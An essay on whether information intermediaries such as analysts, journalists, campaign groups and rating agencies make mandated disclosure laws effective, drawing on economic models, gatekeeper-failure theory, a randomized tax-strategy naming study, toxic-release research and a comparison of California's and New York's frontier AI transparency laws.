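# Information intermediaries and whether they make mandated disclosure work

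## How a mandated disclosure reaches people who can press a firm

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on a firm to publish or file specified information about its conduct, products or finances. The classic example is company accounts, which American law has required publicly traded companies to report in a standard form since the 1930s. Lawmakers have since applied mandated disclosure to food labels, factory pollution, mortgage lending and death rates after heart surgery, and California extended it to the most capable AI models in January 2026. Lawmakers hope that somebody will read the information and act on it, and that the firm, expecting this, will behave better.

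The people a mandated disclosure is meant to protect often do not read it themselves. Most savers, for example, never open a set of company accounts and rely, directly or indirectly, on people who do. An information intermediary is a person or body, other than the disclosing firm or the final user, that collects, interprets, compares or publicises disclosed information.

The reasons for this are political as well as practical. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, list five features that disclosure laws of this type share: the duty is compulsory, the information is standardised, it identifies particular companies, it comes at regular intervals, and its main purpose is to reduce a risk. They also point out that a disclosing firm knows what it stands to lose, while the consumers, investors, employees and neighbours who might benefit each have a small stake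 and rarely organise. Some disclosure laws improve over time and others decay into paperwork, and pressure from outside organisations seems to be one reason for the difference.

### What five kinds of intermediary do with a filing

An analyst at a bank or an investment fund uses figures from a filing to forecast the firm's earnings, then advises clients to buy or sell. A rating agency reduces the filing to a grade on a fixed scale. The best-known agencies, credit rating agencies, grade how likely a borrower is to repay.

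Campaign groups search disclosures for evidence of harm and for someone to blame. Environmental groups use the US Toxics Release Inventory, a factory-by-factory register of toxic releases, in this way, and community groups use banks' reports on who receives their mortgages. Journalists pick out whatever is new or scandalous, ask the firm for its side and publish the result for readers who did not know the filing existed.

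A comparison site takes the same item from every firm, such as a price or a fee, and sorts the firms by it. Of the five intermediaries, it depends most on standardisation, because it can't compare figures that each firm calculated in its own way, whereas a journalist can get a good story from one unusual filing.

### What it costs to read a disclosure

Information can be legally public but inaccessible in practice. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019; final version 2020), a review of research on share investors, divides the use of a disclosure into three steps, each with its own cost.

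- **Awareness** is learning that the disclosure exists. An investor has to monitor the US regulator's online database of filings, or skim a long annual report in case it contains a particular footnote. Many pay a data provider to keep watch for them.
- **Acquisition** is obtaining the report and extracting the item in a usable form. This is cheap for a notice that an executive has sold shares, dearer for a number buried in a footnote, and dearer still for something like the tone of a manager's voice on a conference call.
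- **Integration** is working out what the item implies for the decision at hand. It has no natural stopping point, since more effort buys a better estimate.

Posting a document online reduces the first two of these costs but does little about the third. Still, the first cost alone can determine whether a disclosure has an effect. In April 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission closed the reading room where it had kept some paper filings and began to post scans of them. Share prices then reacted sharply to the contents of such filings, and insiders at the affected firms behaved less opportunistically, although the documents were no easier to understand.

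People will take on a step that requires time or money only if they gain something from it. Blankespoor and colleagues take this point from a 1980 model by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices reflected a filing the moment it appeared, nobody could profit from reading it, so nobody would read it, and prices could not reflect it. Attention is also limited, and even sophisticated investors have to ration it on days when many companies announce their earnings.

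The review finds evidence that managers make disclosures sometimes easier and sometimes harder to read, by adjusting what they disclose, how much and when. Firms may also disclose more when reading becomes easier. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, studied a rule that made American companies attach machine-readable tags to the details in their footnotes. Companies under the rule put more numbers into their footnotes than matched companies that had not yet adopted it.

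Nearly all of this evidence comes from American stock markets, where readers have money at stake and professional tools. A resident trying to understand a factory's chemical releases usually has neither, so using the disclosure probably takes more effort relative to the gain. The division of labour among intermediaries does carry over. Data providers and journalists mostly save people the effort of noticing a disclosure and obtaining it, while analysts and rating agencies sell interpretation. According to Blankespoor and colleagues, there is compelling evidence that data providers and journalists make disclosures easier to process and change how markets respond. Research on social media was still at an early stage when they wrote.

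### One reader on behalf of many

An intermediary can be worth having even when no single reader would bother to study a disclosure. Suppose a chemical plant must file a 300-page safety report every year, and 20,000 people live close enough to care. Knowing what the report implies would be worth an average of $5 to each of them, through better decisions about where to live or when to complain. Studying it would take a trained person 20 hours at $50 an hour, or $1,000. No resident will spend $1,000 to gain $5, so no one reads the report, even though the residents together would gain $100,000 from its contents.

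A local environmental group could instead study the report once, for the same $1,000, and spend another $4,000 delivering a one-page summary to every home. After spending about 50 cents' worth of time reading it, each resident would be $4.50 better off. Residents would gain $90,000 in total, for an outlay of $5,000 by the group.

In general, let *N* be the number of people who would use the information, *g* the gain to each, *c* the cost of studying the filing, *d* the cost of spreading the result and *r* the cost to each person of reading the digest. A person acting alone will study the filing only if *g* > *c*. Studying it once for everybody is worthwhile if

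*N*(*g* − *r*) > *c* + *d*.

With the figures above, 1,112 readers are enough. The advantage grows when people want to compare firms, because the intermediary's study costs rise with the number of filings, not the number of readers.

Anyone can copy the group's summary once it is out, so the residents gain the $90,000 while the group is left with the $5,000 cost. To cover it, the group needs a donor, advertisers, subscribers who won't share the summary with their neighbours, or a payment from the plant itself. Each source of money gives the group a different reason to slant what it reports.

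### The action cycle

A reader who has understood a disclosure has not yet changed anything at the firm. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, describe the rest of the route as an "action cycle" that links the firm with the users of its information:

1. The law compels the firm to release information that it would otherwise have withheld or presented selectively.
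2. Users take the information into their perceptions and calculations.
3. Users change what they do. They buy from someone else, sell their shares, or organise and complain.
4. The firm observes the change and works out what lies behind it.
5. The firm alters its practices or products.

The cycle can break at any of these points, or it can finish and still produce the wrong result. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy that has *effects*, because users and perhaps firms change their behaviour, from one that is *effective*, because the firms' responses significantly advance the policy's aim. In their example, shoppers who read nutrition labels might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or switch to healthier biscuits and eat more of them. Either way, the label has had an effect, but the policy has failed to reduce heart disease.

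Most of the failures they study come earlier, between the first and third steps. People act on new information when it is valuable to them, reaches them when and where they make a decision, and is something they can understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter grade from A to C in the window, summarizing about a hundred inspection criteria. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness, though Daniel Ho and colleagues later disputed the hospital result. The county did the intermediary's work itself by gathering and interpreting the facts and requiring restaurants to display the result.

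Disclosure of chemical hazards at work has been less successful. Since 1983 American employers have had to give workers data sheets on the hazardous substances around them, but in one study that Fung and colleagues report, workers understood only about 60 percent of the information. A union safety committee can explain the rest, but well over 90 percent of workplaces had no union. Even workers who understand the sheets may find it daunting to change jobs or argue with a manager. An intermediary can therefore help workers understand the information, but it is much less clear that it can help them act on it.

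### The expected cost of bad conduct

A simple expression compresses the cycle into something easier to carry from case to case:

**expected cost of bad conduct = *p* × *q* × *L***

A firm that cares only about money will cut a corner whenever the saving is larger than *pqL*, where *p* is the chance that somebody notices the conduct, *q* is the chance that an audience then acts, and *L* is the firm's loss if the audience acts. An "audience" is anyone who can reward or punish the firm after learning what it disclosed: customers, investors, regulators, insurers, staff or neighbours.

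Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skipping a safety test saves a firm $1 million. There is a 5 percent chance that anyone notices and a 20 percent chance that an audience then acts, in which case the firm loses $50 million. The expected cost of skipping the test is $0.5 million, so the firm skips it. If an intermediary raises the chance of notice to 50 percent, the expected cost rises to $5 million and the firm runs the test. But because the expected cost is the product of these three terms, it is zero when no audience is able or willing to act, however good the intermediary's scrutiny.

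The expression leaves out a lot. A firm usually faces several audiences, so one would have to add up *q* × *L* across them. Managers also respond to their own estimates of *q* and *L*, which is why the fourth step of the cycle matters. A firm may learn nothing from an investor who sells quietly and gives no reason.

False alarms are the more serious omission. If the intermediary also accuses well-run firms, with probability *f*, then good conduct has an expected cost too, and the incentive to behave falls to (*p* − *f*) × *q* × *L*. In the example, an intermediary that catches half of the bad firms and wrongly accuses 45 percent of the good ones leaves an incentive of $0.5 million, the same as before it arrived, when there were no false alarms.

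### What frontier AI laws let outsiders see

Three American states now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. California was first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It replaced a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency to ensure safety. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

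The two laws set the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million.

| Information | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public |
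| Report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Public | Public |
| Assessments of risk from the developer's own internal use of its models | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | To the same office within 15 days | To the same office within 72 hours |
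| Public access to incident and internal-use reports | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |

The main public document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or the model's escape from control. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the precautions that follow, how the developer uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (a trained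 model's numerical parameters) from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. Much of the report is routine, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. California requires transparency reports too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

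New York's legislators wrote in their findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The resulting duties are mandatory, but they standardise only the headings. Every developer has to describe thresholds and tests, but each chooses its own. The documents are on company websites, so learning of them and obtaining them takes almost no effort. Using them is still hard, because it takes an expert to work out whether one company's threshold for dangerous biological knowledge is stricter than another's.

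Developers may also redact what they publish. New York and California both allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer makes the redactions itself, but it must describe their character and justification as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full text for five years.

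Outsiders learn least about incidents. A researcher who suspects that a developer lost control of a model last month cannot obtain the incident report from California or New York. From January 2028 the New York office will produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders, but it will anonymise and aggregate the incident information, which makes it of little use to anyone who wants to press a particular company. This secrecy cuts out the intermediaries, though it does not reduce *p* to zero for every audience, because the state reads the filings and may pass them to the attorney general. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

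SB 53 also does not require developers to let an outsider check their claims. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether it had followed its own safety protocol. Legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Even under the earlier version, the attorney general would have received only a high-level summary, which the public would have had no right to see. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe its logic as trusting companies to design and disclose their risk management while government bodies verify their claims. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

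The fines are small relative to the firms' sales. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework. Private parties cannot sue under the Act. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's sales. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *L* can be large for such companies only if most of it comes from customers, investors, staff or other regulators.

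Illinois followed with S.B. 315. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that all three states' laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He regards mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, lists the Illinois measure among those that centre on implementing and publishing a safety framework. A developer subject to all three laws will presumably write one framework to satisfy them all, so outsiders can't count on three separate views of the company.

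In Europe, more of the information goes only to the regulator. The EU's AI Act does not require companies to disclose their security protocols publicly, according to a UC Davis commentary on SB 53. Companies may voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

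## Three views of what intermediaries contribute

The European arrangement gives outsiders less to read than the American laws do. How much that matters depends on what outsiders contribute when they have information to work with, and scholars disagree about this. Some hold that disclosure works mainly through intermediaries. Others credit regulators, courts and the firm's own managers, who may never have seen their figures added up until the law required it. Still others think that intermediaries often mislead the people who rely on them, and that firms learn to please the intermediary instead of behaving better. Several of the scholars hold parts of all three views.

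### How a few informed traders can protect everyone else

The best case for intermediaries comes from the stock market. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), the law professors Gilson and Kraakman asked how share prices could respond so quickly to new information when most traders knew nothing about it. They answered that prices can come to reflect information in four ways, and restated this twenty years later in *MOME in Hindsight*. If every trader knows a fact, the price reflects it at once. If a fact is public but few people have read it, professionals trade on it, and the price adjusts almost as fast. Inside information takes longer because other traders have to infer it from unusual prices and volumes. When nobody knows a fact, traders' combined guesses can still bring it into the price, slowly and imperfectly.

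Mandated disclosure mostly relies on professionals to read it and act on it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a footnote in its annual report reveals a lawsuit that makes them worth only $45. A few investment funds read the footnote and sell until the price has fallen to about $45. A saver who buys the next day pays $45 without having heard of the footnote. She benefits from the funds' reading for free because she trades at the same price as they do.

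The less information costs to obtain, the more widely it spreads and the faster it moves the share price. Newspapers and research analysts matter because they reduce that cost. The expected cost of bad conduct is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that somebody notices, *q* is the chance that an audience then acts, and *L* is the loss. Newspapers and analysts raise *p*. Traders profit by acting first, so *q* is already high, and the fall in the share price makes up at least part of *L*.

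By 2004 Gilson and Kraakman had become more sceptical that the market's institutions worked this well. Shareholders can sell on bad news, but a trader who owns no shares can profit from it only by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. The trader loses money if other investors stay optimistic for long enough. Gilson and Kraakman report that only about 43 percent of American mutual funds had charters that allowed short selling, and that about 2.5 percent of registered investment companies sold short in the six months to April 2003. Borrowing shares also becomes more expensive when investors disagree more about what a share is worth. So an informed minority may find it hardest to move the price when the news is bad and contested, as evidence of misconduct usually is.

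A more basic limit is that shareholders care about a harm only so far as the company will end up paying for it. If a factory's smoke shortens its neighbours' lives, but nobody can sue, fine or boycott the company, even perfectly informed shareholders have no financial reason to sell. Pressure through the share price therefore depends on customers, courts or regulators imposing a loss on the company.

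### Groups that keep a disclosure law alive

Intermediaries may also matter because they lobby. Legislators tend to pass disclosure laws after a scandal, and public attention then moves on. In the *Full Disclosure* chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, Fung, Graham and Weil ask why some of these laws improve anyway. They call a disclosure system sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, becomes more accurate and attracts more users. They argue that it needs political support from organised users or disclosing firms that benefit, preferably both.

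Mortgage disclosure gained organised users when community groups found that they could use banks' lending reports to identify, embarrass and negotiate with discriminatory lenders. In 1988 *The Color of Money*, a series by two reporters at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, drew national attention to banks' avoidance of minority neighbourhoods. In 1992 a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston concluded that race strongly influenced lending decisions. People who had used the data this way had a reason to defend the law and ask for more disclosure, and the law improved on all three counts.

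American unions have had to disclose their finances since 1959, but this has achieved much less. Each level of a union filed separately, and a typical form ran to well over a hundred pages. Until 2000, a member who wanted one had to visit a government office or order a copy by post and pay by the page. Few unions had an internal opposition strong enough to use the reports, so for decades hardly anyone pressed for better ones. When the Bush administration expanded the requirements in 2003, its support came from non-union businesses, and even some long-standing campaigners for union democracy opposed the changes.

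This comparison is suggestive, but the mortgage and union laws differed in more ways than who supported them. Sometimes the disclosing firms themselves want a law extended. Large food companies wanted nutrition labels on products that the law had exempted, and companies ahead in reducing toxic waste successfully pushed to add more industries to the Toxics Release Inventory. An improved law may still not work. Fung, Graham and Weil cite the American terrorist threat warnings, which became somewhat more accurate after 2002 but barely changed what individuals did.

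If this view of user groups is right, *p* × *q* × *L* understates what an intermediary contributes, because it describes a single decision by a firm under a fixed law. A group that wins a better reporting form this year raises *p* for every reader in later years, including readers who have never heard of the group.

### What managers, regulators and courts do without them

A firm has to measure something before it can report it, and the measuring itself may change the firm's conduct. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, developed this idea in *Information as Environmental Regulation* (2001), an article on the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory gives every factory a common measure, which managers can use to track their own plant from year to year, compare it with similar plants and set targets. Regulators, investors and neighbours can make the same comparisons and put pressure on the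 managers, but in Karkkainen's account disclosure can work even if no outsider reads it.

The expected-cost expression leaves this possibility out, because self-measurement changes how much the firm believes it saves by leaving a problem alone. Suppose a plant manager expects to save $200,000 a year by not repairing some leaking valves. The law then requires the plant to add up its releases, and the manager discovers that $250,000 worth of purchased chemicals is escaping through those valves every year. Repairing them would save $50,000 a year, so the manager will do it even if *p* and *q* are both zero.

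Regulators and courts have their own advantages. Fung and colleagues point out that a firm knows clearly what to change under an ordinary rule, whereas under disclosure it has to interpret the reactions of customers or neighbours. A regulator with its own experts can read a filing that no journalist would read and then order a change. Liability can also make companies want better information. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* identifies the main advocates of better hazard data in American workplaces as associations of large manufacturers that use dangerous chemicals and fear being liable for the harm. Those manufacturers also use the data, but they recognised its value without a campaign group's help.

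Kuh (2022) argues in *Informational Regulation, the Environment, and the Public* that the success of public disclosure at changing regulated firms "masks its general failure to speak to the lay public". That failure is a problem for anyone who expects disclosure to work by educating citizens, but less so for those who think it works through intermediaries and never expected the public to read the filings.

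It is hard to tell these mechanisms apart afterwards. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes how the Toxics Release Inventory seemed to reduce pollution solely by forcing companies to disclose it, which helped to inspire many other disclosure laws. But one would expect reported releases to fall whether the pressure came from campaigners, investors, regulators or embarrassed managers. The mechanisms also overlap. Community groups that used mortgage data formed alliances with bank regulators, so an audience with legal powers may act because an intermediary alerted it.

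If mandated disclosure works mainly because firms measure themselves, a firm could report its figures only to its own board with much the same result. If it works mainly through regulators, confidential filings should be enough. Publication is essential only if the public, or someone working on its behalf, adds further pressure.

### The case against mandating disclosure

The harshest critics of disclosure laws, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it. They use the term for laws that make a specialist give a standard set of facts to a novice facing a complicated choice, such as a borrower choosing a loan or a patient considering surgery.

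They argue that most people dislike making decisions of this kind and make them with little information. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions. A form that covers everything relevant is too long to absorb, and a short one leaves out things that matter. Improving one form also leaves people with all the others to read. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), an essay introducing the pair's book of the same name, describes how a federal bureau tested and greatly improved its mortgage disclosure. Borrowers still receive it at closing in a stack of at least fifty forms. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses a little more by adding disclosures.

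In the expected-cost expression, they think *q* is close to zero when the audience is ordinary customers. They consider two forms of the obvious reply that customers don't need to read anything if an expert reads it for them.

One view, the consumer version of the share-price argument, is that a few careful readers of contracts force a seller to offer everyone decent terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that if there were enough such customers, sellers would already be disclosing voluntarily to win their business. A seller can also often give careful readers a better deal without extending it to anyone else. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers keep their right to sue if they opted out of an arbitration clause within thirty days, so reading the small print could benefit the customers who did it but not the rest. Share markets are different because a fund and a saver who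 trade at the same moment get the same price.

The other form relies on consumer watchdogs. The authors reply that watchdogs can get the information without a mandate, often work from their own tests and users' feedback, and may produce findings that are no easier to use than the disclosures. Four years later, Ben-Shahar argued more firmly that reliable intermediaries are "largely substitutes for, not complements to, mandated disclosure" and do not need it for their work.

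They think well of intermediaries but don't believe they make mandated disclosure work. They argue that people want advice more than data, and they praise *Consumer Reports*, Michelin stars and eBay's seller scores for providing it. They exempt Los Angeles's restaurant grades from their criticism of mandated disclosure because a grade is a single fact that anyone can understand.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that intermediaries can do without mandates is convincing for products that a reviewer can buy and test, but much weaker for facts that only the firm has. *Consumer Reports* can test a blender, but it cannot buy a sample of a chemical plant's annual releases or of the loan applications that a bank turned down. Fung and colleagues point out that journalists, consumer groups and competitors cannot compel disclosure, and that only a government can make firms report in a comparable form.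 The mortgage campaigners and the Atlanta reporters depended on figures that the banks had to file. Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence also concerns paperwork handed to customers as they make a choice, so it has less bearing on a public register that researchers can search at leisure.

In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) accuses them of an "antidisclosurism" as indiscriminate as the faith in disclosure they attack. He questions whether sellers would voluntarily disclose enough without mandates. In theory, shoppers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, which should lead all but the worst sellers to disclose. But before American law required nutrition labels in the 1990s, manufacturers typically labelled their low-fat salad dressings and left the high-fat ones unlabelled, although the fat content of the unlabelled ones varied considerably. Sales of the fattiest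 dressings fell significantly once labels were required, so shoppers evidently had not worked out from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were. Shoppers also seem to have used the new labels without much help, so this evidence also counts a little against those who think disclosure works through intermediaries.

Bubb is almost as doubtful about the optimists. *Full Disclosure* classes six of the eight policies it examines most closely as at least moderately effective, and he does not believe that three-quarters of disclosure laws are. He would test each mandate against the alternatives, including outright bans. The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015) accepts most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence but concludes that ineffective disclosure is a symptom of a society that has failed to regulate its markets and lets firms use disclosure to take advantage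 of consumers. If that is right, better intermediaries would also treat only the symptom.

### When the intermediary misleads

All of this assumes that any intermediary reports what it finds. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after concealing debts from its investors, although its auditors had approved the accounts and many analysts had recommended the shares. In *Understanding Enron* (2002), the law professor John Coffee treats the case as a model of "gatekeeper failure". Gatekeepers are professionals, such as auditors, securities analysts and lawyers, who stake their reputations when they vouch for a firm.

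The theory of why anyone should trust a gatekeeper is simple. An auditor has many clients and hopes to keep them for years, so it should not risk its good name for the sake of one. Let *F* be what the auditor gains by approving one client's bad accounts, *e* the chance of exposure, *R* the value of the reputation it would then lose and *D* the damages it would have to pay. It should refuse as long as

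*F* < *e*(*R* + *D*).

The inequality can fail on either side. getAbstract's *Gatekeepers*, a summary of the book in which Coffee later developed his argument, lists conflicts of interest, diminishing competition, declining professional standards and changing corporate cultures as causes of the failures. Conflicts of interest raise *F*, for instance when an auditor also hopes to sell its client consulting work. Diminishing competition can reduce *R*, because a large company with only a few auditors to choose from may have to hire one with a damaged reputation. The law can reduce *D*, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors could not sue an adviser merely for aiding someone else's securities fraud. Credit rating agencies may have had even less reason to worry about *R*. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that regulators, by writing ratings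 into their rules, gave agencies something to sell that didn't depend on the ratings being accurate.

*Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's book, notes that hundreds of companies had to restate their accounts in the wave of scandals that included Enron. That count doesn't show how often gatekeepers fail, because it leaves out the cases where an auditor quietly talked a client out of a misleading figure.

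A bad gatekeeper can be worse than none. Suppose investors who check accounts themselves would catch 20 percent of the false ones. An auditor then starts certifying the accounts, and investors feel safer and stop checking, but the auditor exposes only 10 percent. Adding the auditor has halved *p*, the chance that a false account is caught.

An honest intermediary can also mislead if firms learn to improve the score it gives them without improving anything else. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found American law schools doing this in response to published rankings. According to Fung and colleagues, some companies responded to the Toxics Release Inventory by changing how they estimated their releases, or by switching to unlisted and possibly more toxic chemicals. Such a firm is penalized for a bad number, so the expression still describes its incentive correctly, but *p*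 is now the chance that somebody notices the number.

A score may also be too crude to reward anyone for improving. Bubb reports that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A for hygiene, while in New York a restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its later scores. When dirty and clean kitchens are about equally likely to get a bad grade, restaurants have almost no incentive to clean up.

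A plant manager can also fool head office in the same way by gaming its targets, and a company can fool a regulator by meeting only the letter of a rule. Some gaming can occur alongside real improvement. Fung and colleagues credit toxic-release reporting with leading manufacturers to reduce their overall releases, even though some changes happened only on paper.

### The four questions in dispute

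These disagreements come down to four questions, and each is open to evidence.

1. **Does outside scrutiny change what firms do?** If it does, conduct should improve more at firms that journalists, analysts or campaigners single out than at similar firms that file the same figures and attract no attention. If measuring is what counts, the two groups should improve about equally.

2. **Who acts on what intermediaries find?** If customers or investors do, sales or share prices should respond to a ranking or an exposé. If firms change their conduct while sales and share prices barely move, the pressure is probably coming from regulators, from courts or from managers who care how they compare with their peers.

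3. **What does payment do to the verdict?** A rater that values its reputation above any single fee should judge a paying client as strictly as a firm that pays it nothing. If Coffee is right, raters will be more lenient where there is more money to lose and less chance of exposure.

4. **Do scores track quality?** When a firm's score rises, an independent measure that the firm had no reason to manipulate should improve as well. If only the score rises, the intermediary has changed what the firm reports and left its conduct alone.

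## Does scrutiny by journalists, analysts and campaign groups change firms' conduct?

Journalists and campaigners target firms that are large, famous or behaving badly, and a firm that has had an unusually bad year will often improve in the next one whether or not anybody writes about it. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of the coverage. Belnap (2023), in *The effect of intermediary coverage on disclosure*, avoided this problem by randomizing which companies a campaign group would name.

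### A campaign with randomly chosen targets

The companies had ignored, or barely complied with, a 2016 British law that requires large businesses to publish their tax strategy. The law also applies to any multinational with worldwide revenue above €750 million and a UK subsidiary, however small. A company must explain how it manages tax risks, its attitude to tax planning, how much risk it will accept and how it deals with the tax authority, but it need not say how much tax it pays. It can publish the statement anywhere on the internet, as long as it is free and the public can find it, so anyone who wanted to know which companies had published nothing had to search hundreds of corporate websites.

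Belnap searched for the statements of more than 600 American multinationals and gave the results to the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance. The network's *Brass necks and boilerplate* (2019) reported that he could find no statement for 71 companies, and listed 145 whose statements had fewer than 425 words or shared at least 35 percent of their text with another company's. Nike's and Alphabet's statements were 86 percent the same and differed in little more than the names of the companies and their subsidiaries. Only 8 percent of the pairs of companies with the most similar statements were in similar industries, so the companies had probably copied one another or used the same adviser.

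The report and the media campaign around it targeted two random sets of companies, one drawn from those with no statement and one from those with a poor statement. The rest served as controls, and Belnap then tracked all the companies for six months.

| | Named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with no statement that published one | 59% | 17% |
| Companies with a poor statement that significantly improved it | 7% | 0% |

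Without a control group, the campaign would have received credit for the 17 percent of companies that would have published anyway. Being named raised the share that published by 42 percentage points, a very large effect for a campaign that reached few people and did not move share prices.

The effect on quality was much smaller. More than nine in ten of the companies named for a poor statement left it largely unchanged. Companies that published only after being named produced worse statements, on average, than those that had obeyed the law from the start, and the quickest to respond accounted for the difference. Belnap suspects that many of the responses were symbolic. The campaign had accused these companies of publishing nothing, and almost any document would have been enough to rebut that. Accounting firms and other outside advisers also played a large part in contacting companies and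 advising them on what to publish, which may help explain why so much of the text is similar.

To find out why the companies responded, Belnap surveyed tax executives and compared how different kinds of company reacted. Both the survey and the comparison suggest that companies felt, or expected, pressure from the regulator, perhaps because the report had saved the tax authority the trouble of searching. Executives also mentioned the campaigners, their advisers and investors. However, few executives answered, and those who did may not have known why their company acted or may have preferred not to say. The evidence that naming companies caused them to publish is therefore much stronger than the evidence about whose pressure they were responding to.

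### From publishing a statement to paying more tax

Publishing a tax strategy does not necessarily lead a company to pay more tax. In a draft study of the same British law, Stage and Seregni (2021) and their co-authors found no widespread effect on tax avoidance, which they measured by changes in companies' effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit). Companies, especially those under close public scrutiny, did write more about tax in their annual reports. Much of the extra text was boilerplate, according to *Tax disclosure requirements*, an account of the research from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH).

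Scrutiny may have done more where it concerned facts rather than attitudes. British companies must disclose the location of all their subsidiaries, but some of the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange did not, and the campaign group ActionAid put public pressure on them. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) found that the tax these companies reported rose relative to the rest of the hundred. Unlike Belnap's experiment, this provides evidence about conduct, but ActionAid did not choose its targets at random. Companies that hid their subsidiaries may have had unusually low tax bills that would have risen anyway.

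Companies may also change their conduct before they have to disclose anything. An EU directive requires large multinationals to publish key financial figures for each country, starting in 2026. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, found that companies with more media scrutiny and with ESG scores (ratings of their environmental, social and governance record) raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points after the directive was announced. If the threat of exposure caused the rise, studies that measure effects only from the date of publication miss part of the effect. But other factors may explain the rise, because the most visible multinationals differ from the others in many ways and governments were changing other international tax rules in the same years.

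### What happened to toxic releases in the news

Researchers have long argued about pollution disclosure, mostly over the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or use more than a threshold amount of a listed substance must report how much of it they release. The list began with about 300 substances and had grown to more than 600 by 1995. The plants supply the figures, which may be estimates, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes them. Most of the releases are legal. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective ways of protecting public health.

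The first figures on companies' pollution came out in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies with larger releases, so journalists seem to have directed attention roughly where the law's supporters would have wanted it. Shares in the reporting companies also fell by more than market movements could explain, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out. But press coverage of a company's pollution made no difference to its loss, so investors may have been reacting to the figures rather than the journalism.

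The share-price result is less secure than it looks. Studies of this kind average the returns of many companies so that each company's private luck cancels out. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that every company's toxic-release figures came out on the same day, so any other news that moved their shares that day moved many of them together. In 1990 the date coincided with an announcement by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, that it was raising prices. If the returns of *N* companies have an average correlation of ρ, the margin of error is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

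√(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

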